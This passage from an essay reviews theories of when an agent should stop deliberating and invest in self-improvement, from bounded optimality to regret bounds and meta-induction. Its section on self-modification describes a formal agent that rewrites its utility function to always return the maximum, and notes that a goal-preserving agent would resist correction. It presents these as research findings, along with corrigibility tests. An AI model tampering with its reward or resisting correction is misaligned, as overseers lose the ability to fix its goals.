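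He then describes one that isn't harmless, using a simplified version of a model he developed with the economist Bernard Walliser in 1988. A firm wants to choose the most profitable level of production, which depends on the wage it pays. It employs programmers, at the same wage, to calculate that level. Suppose the firm should make 100 units when the wage is low and 60 when it is high. A program that can give either answer costs more to develop than one that always gives the same answer.

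If the firm ignores the cost of programming, it will choose the program that can output either 100 or 60. If it includes that cost, it will use a program that always outputs 100 when the wage is low, and a different program that always outputs 60 when the wage is high. It makes the same number of units and spends less on programming. But the firm now needs a rule that chooses between the two programs based on the wage, and this rule costs more than one that always picks the same program. When the firm includes this cost too, it will replace the rule with a cheaper one, and it will then need another rule to choose the replacement.

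Each calculation includes the cost of the calculations below it but not its own. Mongin proves that if rules that can lead to more different decisions always cost more, the regress settles only if making the same decision whatever the wage was best from the beginning. Thorstad remarks that agents who always make the same decision are usually irrational, because they ignore evidence.

In this example, though, the firm makes 100 units at the low wage and 60 at the high one no matter how many levels it considers. Only the rule it uses to choose those amounts keeps changing. This won't trouble a manager who just wants to know how much to produce, but it is a problem for someone who wants to show that the firm is using the best procedure, because the work of responding to the wage has only moved to a level where its cost hasn't yet been counted. With other costs, the amount the firm produces could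 change as well.

The model also assumes that the wage affects the cost of deciding at every level, and Mongin says that the regress would be completely different if it didn't. He presents the result as an argument that optimizing can be irrational, but he thinks the argument succeeds only if the burden of proof is on defenders of optimizing.

One possible defense is that the higher levels don't matter, because people can think through only a few of them. Mongin replies that people who stop at some level may not be optimizing at all. An economist might say that they unknowingly behave as though they had optimized the higher levels too. But this requires assuming that thinking at those levels has definite costs, which restarts the regress.

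Mongin believes that a good principle should be *reflectively coherent*, meaning that it gives the same advice about a situation whether or not it is also applied to its own use there. He compares this with an ethical requirement that people not undermine their aims by the way they pursue them, as someone would by killing the intolerant to create a tolerant society. An agent that wants to save time has a similar reason not to spend more time looking for savings than it can save.

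But reflective coherence is easy to achieve. Mongin describes a routine in which the firm optimizes up to some level and always accepts the existing rule above it. The regress then settles immediately, although he admits that such a routine may be grossly inefficient. A policy of always spending a tenth of one's resources on self-improvement and never reviewing the policy is coherent in the same way, whether or not a tenth is a sensible amount. An agent can therefore have a reason to reject a policy because it is incoherent, but a policy's coherence isn't enough to show that it is good.

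### Stopping when a choice is good enough

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Thorstad reports, the philosopher and social theorist Jon Elster suggested a more practical way to end the regress: people should decide at some level to stop deliberating and act, and they should make this choice by *satisficing*. To satisfice is to set a standard in advance and take the first option that meets it. In Thorstad's example, someone who needs a hotel for a conference books the first one they find within five miles that has at least three stars and offers a room with breakfast for less than $150.

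In the running example, an agent might decide to accept any plan it expects to yield at least 1,040 tasks. Searching at once meets this standard, so the agent can begin without thinking about tests. If it had set the standard at 1,060, it would have had to look for a test.

Thorstad objects that satisficing raises the same problem again. The agent has to choose a standard, decide in what order to consider its options, and know when to change the standard if it finds nothing suitable. People often deliberate about each of these. The agent could set the standard without thinking, but then it has no guarantee that its choice will be good enough. Thorstad agrees that agents should make some decisions without higher-level deliberation, but he thinks that a solution to the regress has to explain why, and that Elster's proposal takes it for granted.

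Thorstad also objects to the view that a good-enough choice is rational even when the agent could easily have made a better one. Michael Slote considers it rational for a woman to sell her house for a price that satisfies her, even if she could have asked for more without added delay or risk. Thorstad finds it hard to see why, since she could at least have given the extra money to charity. Accepting the first suitable hotel room is different, because looking at more rooms takes time. The time saved can justify satisficing as a method, but it is a reason to stop only if the agent has some idea of what further searching would bring.

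### Judging each level separately

Another approach is to call an action rational if it results from rational deliberation, which is how Simon defined procedural rationality. Thorstad thinks this hides some mistakes, and he illustrates the problem with a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many intelligent people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

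Experiments suggest that people who give the wrong answer are checking their own thinking, though psychologists once thought they weren't. People are slower and less sure of their answers on problems like this one than on versions without a tempting wrong answer. To avoid every such mistake, they would have to never rely on a quick answer, which would take far too much effort. So a person may manage their thinking well and still answer 10 cents. If an answer is rational whenever it results from well-managed thinking, then 10 cents is a rational answer, which Thorstad can't accept.

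He proposes judging each level separately. An action is rational if no other available action has a higher expected value. A way of deliberating is rational if no other way has a higher expected value once its costs are included, and the same applies to ways of choosing how to deliberate. A person can therefore do well at one level and badly at another.

In the running example, an agent that searches at once is right to search rather than work, since it expects to complete 1,044 tasks instead of 1,000. But if it knew of a perfect test that took 10 hours, it was wrong not to deliberate further, because using the test would have raised the expected number to about 1,074. The agent might have a habit of acting immediately on questions of this kind, and that habit could still be the best one available if most of the questions were too small to be worth 10 hours.

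In a more serious example from Thorstad, a mother who is short of money concentrates on feeding her children and keeping the lights on, and so doesn't think carefully about a loan. She borrows too much, and her family loses its home. Thorstad holds that taking the loan was irrational, but that she may have divided her attention as well as anyone could. Someone who knew only about the loan couldn't tell whether she had divided her attention badly.

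On this view, people don't need to solve an infinite series of decisions all at once. They face a decision at a given level only if they have real options there, which may be true of just the first few levels. At the twelfth level, the best option may be to do nothing, because any deliberation would take too much time and effort and be too unreliable. People also don't have to analyze the levels they do face, since they may be able to decide whether to keep thinking based on a feeling of confidence or doubt. Thorstad cites research suggesting that humans, and perhaps other animals, can use such feelings effectively.

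This answers Lin's question in one sense. It is rational to stop when no available form of further deliberation is worth the time and effort it would take, and the agent doesn't first have to prove this. But Thorstad describes what makes stopping correct without telling the agent when to stop. An agent that feels confident and stops after one level may be right, but one that feels equally confident after 49 failed tests is probably wrong. The agent can't use the standard to tell these cases apart unless it can estimate what more thinking would achieve. Whether a rational standard may depend on facts the agent can't check is a separate dispute.

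The levels also depend on each other, even when they are judged separately. A 10-hour test gains the agent about 30 tasks if it will act on the result, but wastes about 12 if it is so attached to searching that it will search regardless of the result. An agent deciding whether to deliberate therefore has to predict how well it will choose afterward, including its likely mistakes.

### Settling the question for many decisions

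An agent that often faces similar questions can decide once how to handle them. For example, a firm might keep a team whose regular job is to improve its operations, or it might wait until something goes wrong and then take people off other work to fix it.

Like the tool for checking option B, a permanent team is worthwhile only if the firm uses it often enough. If maintaining the team takes 50 hours a year and the team solves each problem in 3 hours, while people taken from other work would need 8, the team saves time when the firm has more than 10 problems a year.

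The regress adds to the case for a permanent team. A firm without one also has to decide, each time, whether the problem deserves attention and who should deal with it. If this takes 2 more hours per problem, the team becomes worthwhile at 8 problems a year instead of 11. A permanent team lets one round of higher-level deliberation cover many decisions, but someone still has to decide how often to review the arrangement, since the firm may go on paying for the team long after the problems have become rare.

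Repetition also raises the limit on how much deliberation can be worth. In the running example, thinking about whether to search could gain the agent at most 41 tasks. If an agent with far more time expected to face a hundred separate choices like this one, a perfect way of making them could be worth up to 4,100 tasks. This higher limit leaves room for much more deliberation, but it depends on a forecast of how many such choices there will be.

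## Judging a design from outside and from inside

A permanent team lets a firm settle one question for many decisions. A designer can settle far more at once by choosing the whole program that an agent will run. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian proposed judging agents by this choice. A program has *bounded optimality* if no other program the same machine can run would do better on average in a given class of environments. It maximizes

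V(l, M, E)

over all programs l that machine M can run, where E is the class of environments, with the probability of each, and V is the expected value of the results.

Older standards required more than any machine could do. A perfectly rational chess player always makes the move with the highest expected value, but no computer can find that move before its clock runs out. A program that eventually finds it may take 10^50 times too long. But a computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold only 2^67,108,864 different programs. That number has about 20 million digits, but it is finite, so at least one of those programs has the best expected results under tournament rules, and a standard that requires only the best program for the machine can always be met.

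The regress doesn't arise for the agent, because the agent never chooses its program. It doesn't need to know that the program is good, or even what it is for, since Russell and Subramanian treat the measure of value as belonging to the designer, and it need not be part of the agent. An agent that starts work at hour zero without deliberating may have the best program for its machine, better than one that reasons carefully about searching.

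### A machine that sorts mail

Russell and Subramanian worked this out for a machine that reads the postal code on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. It reads the code with a neural network, and slower networks are more accurate. The machine has to act when the next letter arrives, but it doesn't know when that will be. It can run several networks in turn and then use the answer from the most accurate one that has finished.

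Suppose it has three networks that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and are right 20, 50 and 70 percent of the time, as in one of the paper's examples. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds. The slowest network finishes before the next letter arrives only 30 percent of the time, so on its own it sorts 0.3 × 0.7, or 21 percent, of letters correctly.

| Program | Letters sorted correctly |
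|---|---|
| 2-second network | 16% |
| 5-second network | 25% |
| 7-second network | 21% |
| 2-second, then 5-second | 25% |
| 2-second, then 7-second | 21% |

No program for this machine does better than 25 percent. In a larger simulation with 40 networks, the best sequence had a clearer advantage. At about six letters a minute, it did about 7 percent better than the best single network, with no extra computing power. It also handled greater variation in arrival times better.

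Exact optimality is hard to prove for more complicated agents, so Russell and Subramanian also defined a looser standard. A program is *asymptotically* bounded-optimal if, for some fixed number k, a machine k times as fast lets it do at least as well as any other program does on the original machine. This has to hold for the worst case in all sufficiently complex environments, with the same k throughout.

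With this slack, one program can serve every pattern of arrivals. The program runs the best choice for a 1-second deadline, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, then 8, and so on. With the three networks, it does nothing for the 1-second deadline, runs the 2-second network once for the 2-second deadline and again for the 4-second deadline, and then runs the 7-second network for the 8-second deadline. On a machine four times as fast, it has a 20 percent answer after half a second and a 70 percent answer after 2.75 seconds. At every moment, its answer on the faster machine is at least as good as the best program's answer on the original machine.

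Four times as much computation is always enough to make up for not knowing the deadline. The earlier attempts together take about as long as the last one, which doubles the computation needed. The real deadline may also be almost twice as long as the last one the program has prepared for, which doubles it again.

On the original machine, though, the same program would sort only 16 percent of letters correctly. An agent deciding whether to improve can't ignore a loss of that size. The search in the running example would at best halve the time per task, and the looser standard disregards a fixed factor of two. Under that standard, an agent that never looked for the faster method would rank as highly as one that already had it.

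### What the designer has to know

A designer who knows that letters always arrive 8 seconds apart should use the 7-second network, which then sorts 70 percent of them correctly. If the letters start arriving every 6 seconds, the same program never finishes sorting one, so its bounded optimality depended on the time between letters.

Suppose the agent with 1,000 hours has a machine that can run only two programs, one that always searches and one that always starts work without searching. If p, the chance that the search succeeds, is 0.02 in half of the agent's possible environments and 0.30 in the rest, the searching program averages 1,044 tasks and is bounded-optimal. If p is 0.30 in only a tenth of them, the searching program averages about 943 tasks and the other program is better. The agent may be unable to tell which mix of environments it faces, but someone judging its program from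 outside has to know this to say whether the program is good.

The designer also has to compare the programs. With three networks there are few combinations to check, but nobody can go through 2^67,108,864 chess programs one by one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a related theory, computational rationality, treats the work of searching for the best program as outside the agent's problem. But the designer still has to do that work and, with limited time, decide how long to keep comparing programs. The designer therefore faces nostalgebraist's question in the agent's place.

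Learning can supply part of the missing information. Russell and Subramanian considered a procedure that learns the networks from examples and estimates how accurate each one is. If each network is within 0.02 of the best of its speed, and each estimate is within 0.01 of the truth, the resulting program is within 0.04 of the best. This holds with high probability if the procedure has enough examples. But the procedure requires the running times and the pattern of arrivals to be known, and it runs outside the agent.

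They expected more difficulty with an agent that does its own learning. If its program is too small to handle everything it will meet, there may be no stable best program, and it will have to keep rewriting itself to suit the near future. Its learning may also change which problems it meets later. An agent investing in self-improvement is in this position, and the theory offers no proof for this case.

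### Environments and natural selection

Psychologists who study *ecological rationality* also judge a way of deciding by how well it suits its surroundings. Where insects sit on plants and few are flying, a bird does better picking them off leaves than chasing them through the air. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a decision strategy can likewise be irrational in one environment and entirely rational in another.

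A rule that ignores evidence can even outperform one that uses it. Suppose one agent always searches, while another searches only if at least one of five earlier searches succeeded. Where p is always 0.2, all five fail about a third of the time, and the second agent then wrongly declines to search. It averages 1,054 tasks, compared with 1,080 for the agent that always searches. Where p is always 0.02, the second agent does better, averaging 992 tasks compared with 918.

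Statisticians describe this as a trade-off between bias and variance. A fixed rule has a built-in bias that may be wrong, but it doesn't change with random variation in the data. The trade-off explains how simple rules can outperform more complex ones, but it doesn't show which rule suits an environment the agent doesn't yet understand.

Natural selection can fit a program to its surroundings without a designer. Animals whose inherited habits suit their surroundings tend to leave more descendants, so the habits spread, and no animal has to know why they work. But selection acts only on variants that have appeared, and only through how they fared in past conditions. It also favors habits that lead to more descendants, which may not be the animal's or person's goal. Someone who inherits a habit of exploring therefore has some reason to think it once helped their ancestors, but much less reason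 to think it suits a decision about research budgets.

Scientists who use rational analysis assume that evolution and learning have adapted the mind well to its environment, and they explain behavior as the best solution to some problem. Studies that find near-optimal perception and movement support this assumption in those areas. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when behavior doesn't match the predicted solution, researchers commonly respond by changing their description of the goal or the environment. A researcher with enough freedom to do this could make almost any allocation of resources look optimal, so the standard would rule out very little.

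Culture can pass on good programs faster than genes can. Most people can imitate what already works, while a few try to improve it. But imitators also copy bad habits, because learning quickly from others means taking a good deal on trust.

### Norms that apply without the agent's agreement

In all these cases, an agent can have a good program that it couldn't defend. Philosophers disagree about whether a standard of rationality can apply to an agent in that position. In *Metanormative Regress*, Tarsney approaches the question through moral uncertainty.

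Suppose a person is 60 percent confident in a moral theory on which option A is better by 1 point, and 40 percent confident in one on which option B is better by 10. Under a rule called My Favorite Theory, they should follow the theory they find most probable, so they should choose A. Under another rule, they should maximize expected *choiceworthiness*, which is how much reason there is to choose an option. B is then better by 3.4 points. If the person is unsure which rule is right, they seem to need a third rule to choose between the two, and then a fourth if they are unsure about the third.

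Tarsney calls a norm *internal* if it applies only to people who have enough confidence in it or in its verdict, and *external* if it applies to people whatever they believe about it. He argues for *externalism*, the view that at least one norm is external. He starts from the claim that a reasonable person should have some doubt about norms at every level. If every norm were internal, such a person would need a higher norm to deal with each doubt, and would never reach one that permitted them to act. Since rational people can surely sometimes act, at least one norm must apply to them despite their doubts.

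The argument differs from the regress in the previous section because it concerns ideal agents, for whom thinking takes no time. Counting the time spent on deliberation therefore can't stop this regress. Tarsney then extends the conclusion to ordinary people, because it would be odd to demand more justification from the agents least able to provide it.

One reply is that all the rules above some level might agree. Philip Trammell proved that they do under strong assumptions. Among other things, he assumed that every rule scores options on a common scale and that each score is a compromise between the scores one level below. My Favorite Theory's scores aren't compromises, so for a person who takes it seriously, the rules may never agree.

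Tarsney also points out that people can be wrong about what rationality requires. If a requirement applied only to those who believed in it, believing that an option was rational could be enough to make it so, and there would be nothing for the belief to be right or wrong about.

He proposes a single external norm, the *enkratic principle*, which requires people to respond appropriately to their beliefs about what they have reason to do. For the sake of argument, he interprets this as maximizing expected choiceworthiness. What the norm requires of a person depends on their doubts about morality but not on their doubts about the norm itself.

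Tarsney uses a case from the philosopher Abelard Podgorski to argue against the view that people should simply follow the correct moral theory, whatever they believe. A person gives two theories equal credence and can choose a safe option worth 0 or a risky one with two equally likely outcomes. One theory values the first outcome at 1 and the second at −2, and the other theory reverses these values. On either theory alone, the risky option has an expected value of −0.5, so the safe one is better. But the person also knows that the risky option will produce whichever outcome the true theory values at 1. The risky option is therefore certain to be worth 1, yet someone following the true theory alone would turn it down.

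In the running example, suppose p is 0.5 and the agent agrees that only completed tasks matter but believes that rational agents never gamble with their time. On Tarsney's view, it should still search, because it expects to complete 1,350 tasks by searching and 1,000 by working.

### Whether such a norm helps the agent choose

Internalists object that an external norm doesn't help an agent decide. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli holds that people can't guide their behavior by norms they are uncertain about. If an agent doubts that it should maximize anything, telling it to do so doesn't help it decide.

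The externalist Brian Weatherson replies, in a passage Tarsney quotes, that anyone who proposes a theory has to decide how to judge people who reject it. Even Sepielli's theory holds people to a standard they might sincerely reject. The reply seems right to me as far as it goes, since an internalist who says how everyone should handle doubt has stated a norm for everyone.

Externalism removes the demand that an agent justify its rule, then justify that justification, and so on, but it doesn't make every external norm usable. "Run the best program your machine can run" and "search if your estimate of p is above 1/9" can both apply to an agent that has never justified them. The first would make the agent search through a number of programs that is millions of digits long, while the second takes a moment once the agent has an estimate. Externalism can't supply that estimate, and it doesn't determine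 which rules should be external. Tarsney had independent reasons for choosing his.

### Methods that recommend themselves

An agent might at least check whether a method does well by its own standards. In 1971 the philosopher David Lewis called a method of learning from evidence *immodest* if, by its own estimate, no rival would be more accurate. He compared a method that failed this test to a consumer magazine that rated a competing magazine above itself, so that readers who fully trusted its advice would have to stop following it.

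Suppose one method estimates p at 0.08 and another at 0.3. A forecast's penalty is the square of its distance from the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. If p is 0.08, the first method has an expected penalty of 0.074 and the second 0.122. If p is 0.3, the first has an expected penalty of 0.258 and the second 0.210. Each method therefore has the lower expected penalty when judged by its own estimate, even though at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

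So an agent that trusts a method completely needs it to be immodest, but immodesty is little evidence that the method is good. Tarsney cites the philosopher Adam Elga's related view that certain rules for forming beliefs "must be dogmatic with respect to their own correctness". An agent that examines its rules only by applying them will often conclude that they are good.

An agent with limited time can also keep using a quick method that rates a slower one as more accurate, if the extra accuracy isn't worth the time. But the agent should worry if its method recommends a rival that the agent could adopt immediately without giving anything up.

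### Whether an agent can assess itself as others can

nostalgebraist came to the question of self-improvement partly through a puzzle about assessing powerful agents. If people are capable enough to assess an agent in some way, the argument runs, an equally capable agent must be able to assess itself in that way. Conversely, if such an agent can't assess itself in that way, people can't do it either. If no agent can justify its own allocation policy, then nobody can justify the policy of an agent as strong as themselves.

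This works only if capability is all an assessment requires. A mail sorter as clever as its designers could follow the proof that its program is the best if it had the months they had, but it has only ten seconds between letters.

An observer may also be better placed than the agent to judge its design. Someone watching a thousand copies of an agent can see how often their searches succeed, while each copy sees only its own. There are also facts about itself that an agent can't work out, however capable it is. For example, an agent that predicts whether it will search and then does the opposite can never predict its choice correctly. An observer with the same computing power can run a copy, watch what it does, and predict the original perfectly, provided the original doesn't learn of the prediction.

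The converse fails for the same reasons, since an agent may be unable to assess itself because of its position. Observers can also check some results of agents far stronger than themselves. Finding the factors of a large number can be very hard, but anyone with a calculator can check proposed factors by multiplying them.

The argument is more convincing about general principles. A research team that has no account of how to divide resources between work and improvement can't apply one to another team, however much time it has and however well it can observe that team. It can compare results or run tests, but even as an outside judge it is limited, because it will have chosen those tests by some method it hasn't examined.

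Designers can sometimes give an agent the benefit of an assessment it couldn't make itself, by working out the best sequence of networks in advance and installing only the sequence. nostalgebraist wanted a theory that reduces to rules fast enough for the agent to use, and for the mail sorter the installed sequence is such a rule. But the agent doesn't receive the reasons for the rule, so if the mail changes, it won't detect that the rule is no longer good.

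### Improvements that change what the agent wants

So far, the agent's goals have stayed the same while it improved, but learning often changes what people care about. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches people something they couldn't have learned without having it and also changes their values. Her best-known example is becoming a parent. People can't fully imagine the result beforehand, and afterward they may judge it by different standards.

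Suppose the agent with 1,000 hours writes one essay per hour, each worth 1 to it. A 100-hour course would double its speed but make it care about writing reviews instead. It would then write 1,800 reviews, each worth 1 by its new values but only 0.4 by its old ones. By its old values, the course yields 720, compared with 1,000 for skipping it. By its new values, the course yields 1,800. The agent will be glad of its choice either way, so its later satisfaction can't determine whether it should take the course.

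The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has proposed that people judge each possible life by a weighted average of the values they would hold at different times in it. If w is the weight on the agent's later values, the course is worth

720(1 − w) + 1,800w,

which is more than 1,000 if w is above about 0.26. The agent still has to choose w, and to measure old and new values on a common scale. It also has to guard against a shortcut. With any weight on later values, it could gain by coming to value something very easy, such as sitting still, if it could come to value it highly enough.

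*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies this shortcut in formal agents. At each step, the agent acts on the world and can also change its future behavior or its utility function, which measures how good a result is. In one example, a chess program rewarded for winning finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns the maximum, so it no longer has a reason to play well.

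Whether it uses the bug depends on how it values the future. A hedonistic agent judges the future by whatever utility function it will have then, so it replaces its program. An ignorant agent uses its current function but doesn't foresee that changing itself will change what it does. It sees no difference between keeping its program and replacing it, so it may do damage by accident. A realistic agent foresees the effects and judges them by its current function. It sees that the altered program would stop winning games, so it doesn't use the bug.

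Everitt and colleagues proved that the ability to self-modify is harmless only for the realistic kind of agent. Such an agent can still make itself faster, provided its later choices are as good by its current values. In the essay example, it would decline the course because it gives no weight to its later values. A person might not want to be so firm, because the same reasoning would also protect a mistaken goal, and the agent would resist anyone trying to correct it.

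*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives formal conditions for goals that avoid both problems, so that the agent has no reason to prevent a change to its goal or cause one. One test checks whether the agent is rewarded for changing goals. Suppose an agent expects a reward of 10 if it keeps its goal and 12 if it switches. The test lowers the 12 to 10. If the agent's best action then changes, the original goal gave the agent a reason to tamper with that goal.

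An agent can also damage its ability to learn while its goal stays the same. According to *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026), changes that raise expected utility now can weaken the conditions the agent needs to learn later. For instance, if an agent keeps enlarging the range of models it can adopt, a limited number of corrections may no longer be enough to show which model will work in new cases.

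The proof about realistic agents assumes that they always choose the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens if an agent only comes close. They considered an agent whose choice at the start is within ε of the best possible total, where each later step counts for γ times as much as the one before. By step t, the expected value it has lost from that point on can be as large as

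min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)).

Suppose ε is 0.1 and γ is 0.9, which makes 10 the most the agent could get. The possible loss starts at 0.1, grows to about 1 by step 23, and reaches 10 by step 45. At the start, value at step 45 counts for only about a hundredth as much as value now, so an agent can ruin everything after that point and still be within 0.1 of the best. The agent at step 45 has the same utility function and would strongly disagree with that choice. If the agent couldn't modify itself and stayed within 0.1 of the best at every step, its possible loss would stay at 0.1.

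An agent that optimizes perfectly with slightly wrong information is safer in this respect. If its utility function is off by at most 0.01 at each step, it can lose up to 0.2, but the limit is the same at step 45 as at step 1. It makes no change that looks worse by its own nearly correct standard, so its errors don't build up.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that real agents will decline this fast. They also considered whether an agent would be more careful about changing itself if it knew the size of its own errors. In their model this might not help, because the agent could make the same errors when thinking about its errors.

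## Rules that come with guarantees instead of forecasts

An agent that can't forecast how much work lies ahead can still limit the time it loses by not knowing. Suppose an improvement that is certain to work takes 100 hours to make and cuts each task from an hour to half an hour, but the agent doesn't know how many tasks will arrive. The improvement saves time overall only if there are more than 200 tasks, in which case the agent should make it before starting work.

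The agent can begin with the slow method and count the time it loses. Each slow task wastes half an hour, so after 200 tasks the agent has wasted 100 hours. If another task arrives, the agent makes the improvement.

Let n be the number of tasks, and count as wasted any time beyond the half hour that every task needs. An agent that knew n would waste n/2 hours by never improving or 100 hours by improving at the start, whichever was less. An agent that follows the rule wastes the same n/2 hours if n is at most 200. If n is larger, it wastes 100 hours on slow work and 100 on the improvement, when it could have wasted only 100 in total. The rule therefore guarantees that the agent never wastes more than twice as many hours as it would have if it had known n. Counting all hours, it never takes more than one and a half times as long.

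Computer scientists call this the *ski-rental problem*, after a skier who must choose between renting and buying skis without knowing how many days they will ski. No other fixed threshold has a better guarantee. If the agent improves after wasting 50 hours and the work then ends, it has lost 150 hours, when never improving would have lost 50. If it waits until it has wasted 200 hours, it may lose 300, when improving at the start would have lost 100. An agent that picks its threshold at random, with suitable odds, can lower the ratio from 2 to about 1.58 on average, provided the amount of work doesn't depend on the threshold it picks.

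The same rule works when the improvement may fail. Suppose the agent in the running example doesn't know its deadline or p, the chance that its 100-hour search will succeed. It works for 200 hours and then searches. Whenever the deadline comes, the agent will have completed at least half as many tasks as it could have if it had known the deadline and the search result in advance. The worst case is a deadline at hour 300, just as a successful search ends. The agent has then completed 200 tasks but could have completed 400 by searching first. If the deadline is at hour 1,000, the agent completes 1,600 of a possible 1,800 tasks if the search succeeds and 900 of a possible 1,000 if it fails.

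But the rule also doesn't use useful information that the agent may have. If the agent knows that it has 1,000 hours and that p is 0.05, it can expect 935 tasks if it follows this rule and 1,000 if it never searches.

This kind of guarantee also gives an agent some reason to spend a fixed share of its time on self-improvement. If improvement at all levels together never takes more than a tenth of the hours so far, and no improvement slows the agent down, it will always have completed at least 90 percent of the tasks it would have completed by only working. This limits how much the agent can lose to the predator in nostalgebraist's parable, and this reason for investing doesn't depend on a record of success. But at that share, an agent with 1,000 hours would finish the search just as its time ran out. With a share of one half, it could finish at hour 200 and complete 1,700 tasks if the search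 succeeded, though it could lose half its output if the deadline came earlier. The agent still has to decide how much to risk for a gain it can't estimate.

### Trying every program

In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin described a search that covers even methods nobody has thought of. It applies to problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a large number. The agent runs every possible program in parallel and checks whatever they produce. It gives a program of l bits a share of about 1/2^l of its time, so each extra bit halves the share. If some program of that length solves the problem in t steps, the search finds a solution within about

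2^l × t

steps, plus the time for checking. The factor 2^l stays the same however large the problem becomes, so on large problems the running time of the search grows no faster than that of the best program.

That constant factor is usually enormous. For a program that runs in a second, the search may take 12 days if the program is 20 bits long and 4 × 10^22 years if it is 100 bits long, which is only about a dozen characters of text. In the parable, the new algorithm is about N times faster than the old one, where N is the size of the problem. If the new algorithm is 100 bits long, an agent using Levin's search will do worse than one using the old algorithm until N exceeds about 10^30.

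Marcus Hutter later reduced the factor to 5 by having the agent look for proofs that a program is correct and fast. His method adds a fixed amount of time for finding the proofs, which is also far too large for practical use.

### When to start again

Guarantees can require fewer resources when the agent already has a method and only needs to know when to abandon an attempt. In *Optimal Speedup of Las Vegas Algorithms* (1993), Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman studied algorithms that always give a correct answer but take a random amount of time. Suppose each attempt has a 10 percent chance of succeeding after exactly an hour and otherwise never succeeds. An agent that knew this would restart every hour and finish in 10 hours on average, while one that never restarted would have a 90 percent chance of never finishing.

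For an agent that doesn't know the odds, Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman proposed attempts of these lengths:

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

After the first 15 attempts, the agent has spent 8 hours on attempts of each length. It therefore never commits to a single guess about how long an attempt should last. In this example it finishes in about 17 hours on average.

The proven guarantee is much weaker. If the best fixed length would lead to an average of L hours, the schedule takes at most

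192L(log₂ L + 5)

hours on average, which is about 16,000 when L is 10. They also proved that no schedule chosen without knowing the odds can avoid the logarithm in general. An agent that relied only on the proof would have little reason to use the schedule within its 1,000 hours, although the schedule would probably serve it well.

The guarantee also assumes that every attempt starts from scratch with the same odds. That may suit an agent whose searches depend on a lucky starting point, but someone learning a language would lose what they had learned by starting again each week.

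### Following the methods that have done best

Suppose an agent has ten methods and 1,000 tasks, and doesn't know which method will turn out best. A method's loss on each task is a number between 0 and 1, such as the fraction of the task left undone. After each task, the agent learns what every method's loss would have been. Its *regret* is its total loss minus that of the best single method.

*Exponential weighting* keeps this regret small. The agent gives each method a weight of e^(−ηL), where L is the method's total loss so far and η sets how strongly the agent reacts to losses. It then divides the next task among the methods in proportion to their weights, or picks one method at random with those odds. With η at about 0.136, a method that has lost 10 more than the leader has about a quarter of the leader's weight, and one that has lost 50 more has about a thousandth.

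The proof follows W, the sum of all the weights, which starts at K, the number of methods. Whenever the agent loses an amount ℓ, the logarithm of W falls by at least ηℓ − η²/8. But W can never fall below the weight of the best method, which is e^(−ηL*) if that method's total loss is L*. After n tasks, this implies that

regret ≤ (ln K)/η + ηn/8.

The first term accounts for the loss from not knowing at the start which method is best, and the second for the loss from reacting to what may be noise. For 10 methods and 1,000 tasks, the best η makes each term about 17, so the agent loses at most about 34 more than the best method. If the agent picks methods at random, this limit applies to its average regret.

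The proof makes no assumption about where the losses come from. They could follow a pattern, change without warning or come from an opponent who knows the rule. With 1,000 methods instead of 10, the limit rises only to about 59. With 10 methods and 100,000 tasks, it rises to 339, but this is about a third of a percent of the greatest possible loss. A version of the rule that can be used without knowing the number of tasks in advance has a looser limit, about 85 for 10 methods and 1,000 tasks.

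### A reason to trust a track record

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz thinks results like this justify following a track record. David Hume had argued that people can't justify induction, the practice of expecting past patterns to continue, by saying that it has worked so far, because this argument already relies on induction. Someone who always expected past patterns to break could argue just as circularly that their method had failed so far and would therefore succeed next time.

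Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, argues for induction in two steps. The first is a mathematical proof that *meta-induction*, which bases predictions on the track records of competing methods, is optimal among the available methods. The second is the observation that ordinary induction has the best record so far, so meta-induction favors it. The argument isn't circular because the proof doesn't assume that the future will resemble the past. The proof guarantees only that the agent will do nearly as well as its best available method, which may itself fail.

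Copying whichever method has the best record isn't enough. Suppose there are two methods, and each one fails exactly when the agent copies it. After 1,000 rounds the agent has lost 1,000, while the better method has lost at most 500. An agent that uses exponential weighting would lose at most about 19 more than the better method, whatever the two methods did.

A standard should rest on more than "it worked". An agent that follows records in this way has a reason it can state beforehand, and the arithmetic takes almost no time.

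Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, concludes that the argument achieves a lot, but with some qualifications. One is that the second step needs the strong factual assumption that something like a scientific method exists and has been much more successful than its rivals. Another is that the argument justifies following the scientific method only for now, because meta-induction will follow another method if that one becomes more successful.

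"For now" may be enough for an agent choosing how to do its next task, since it can choose again afterward, but not for one that wants to spend 100 hours building a tool for whichever method is ahead today. The tool will be useful only if the agent keeps using that method, and the guarantee gives no reason to expect that it will. Schurz has replied to this objection by arguing that meta-induction justifies generalizations as well as the next prediction.

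The guarantee also compares the agent only with the methods in its pool. Sterkenburg (2019) argues that the justification needs a kind of optimality that can handle an expanding pool. Schurz has a theorem for pools that grow more slowly than exponentially, so an agent can add methods as it discovers them. He also recommends improving the pool, but the guarantee doesn't determine how much time an agent should spend on this. If all ten methods take an hour per task, an agent can have no regret and still work at half the speed of one that spent 100 hours finding an eleventh.

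### Where self-improvement weakens the guarantee

In the example with ten methods, the agent learned what every method would have lost, but an agent that spends a month redesigning its software usually learns only how that redesign turned out. To estimate the other losses, it has to try the other methods from time to time. Whenever it tries one, it divides the observed loss by the probability of choosing that method, which makes its loss estimates correct on average, even for methods it rarely chooses. For 10 methods and 1,000 tasks, a standard rule of this kind guarantees an expected regret of at most about 215, compared with 34 when the agent sees every result.

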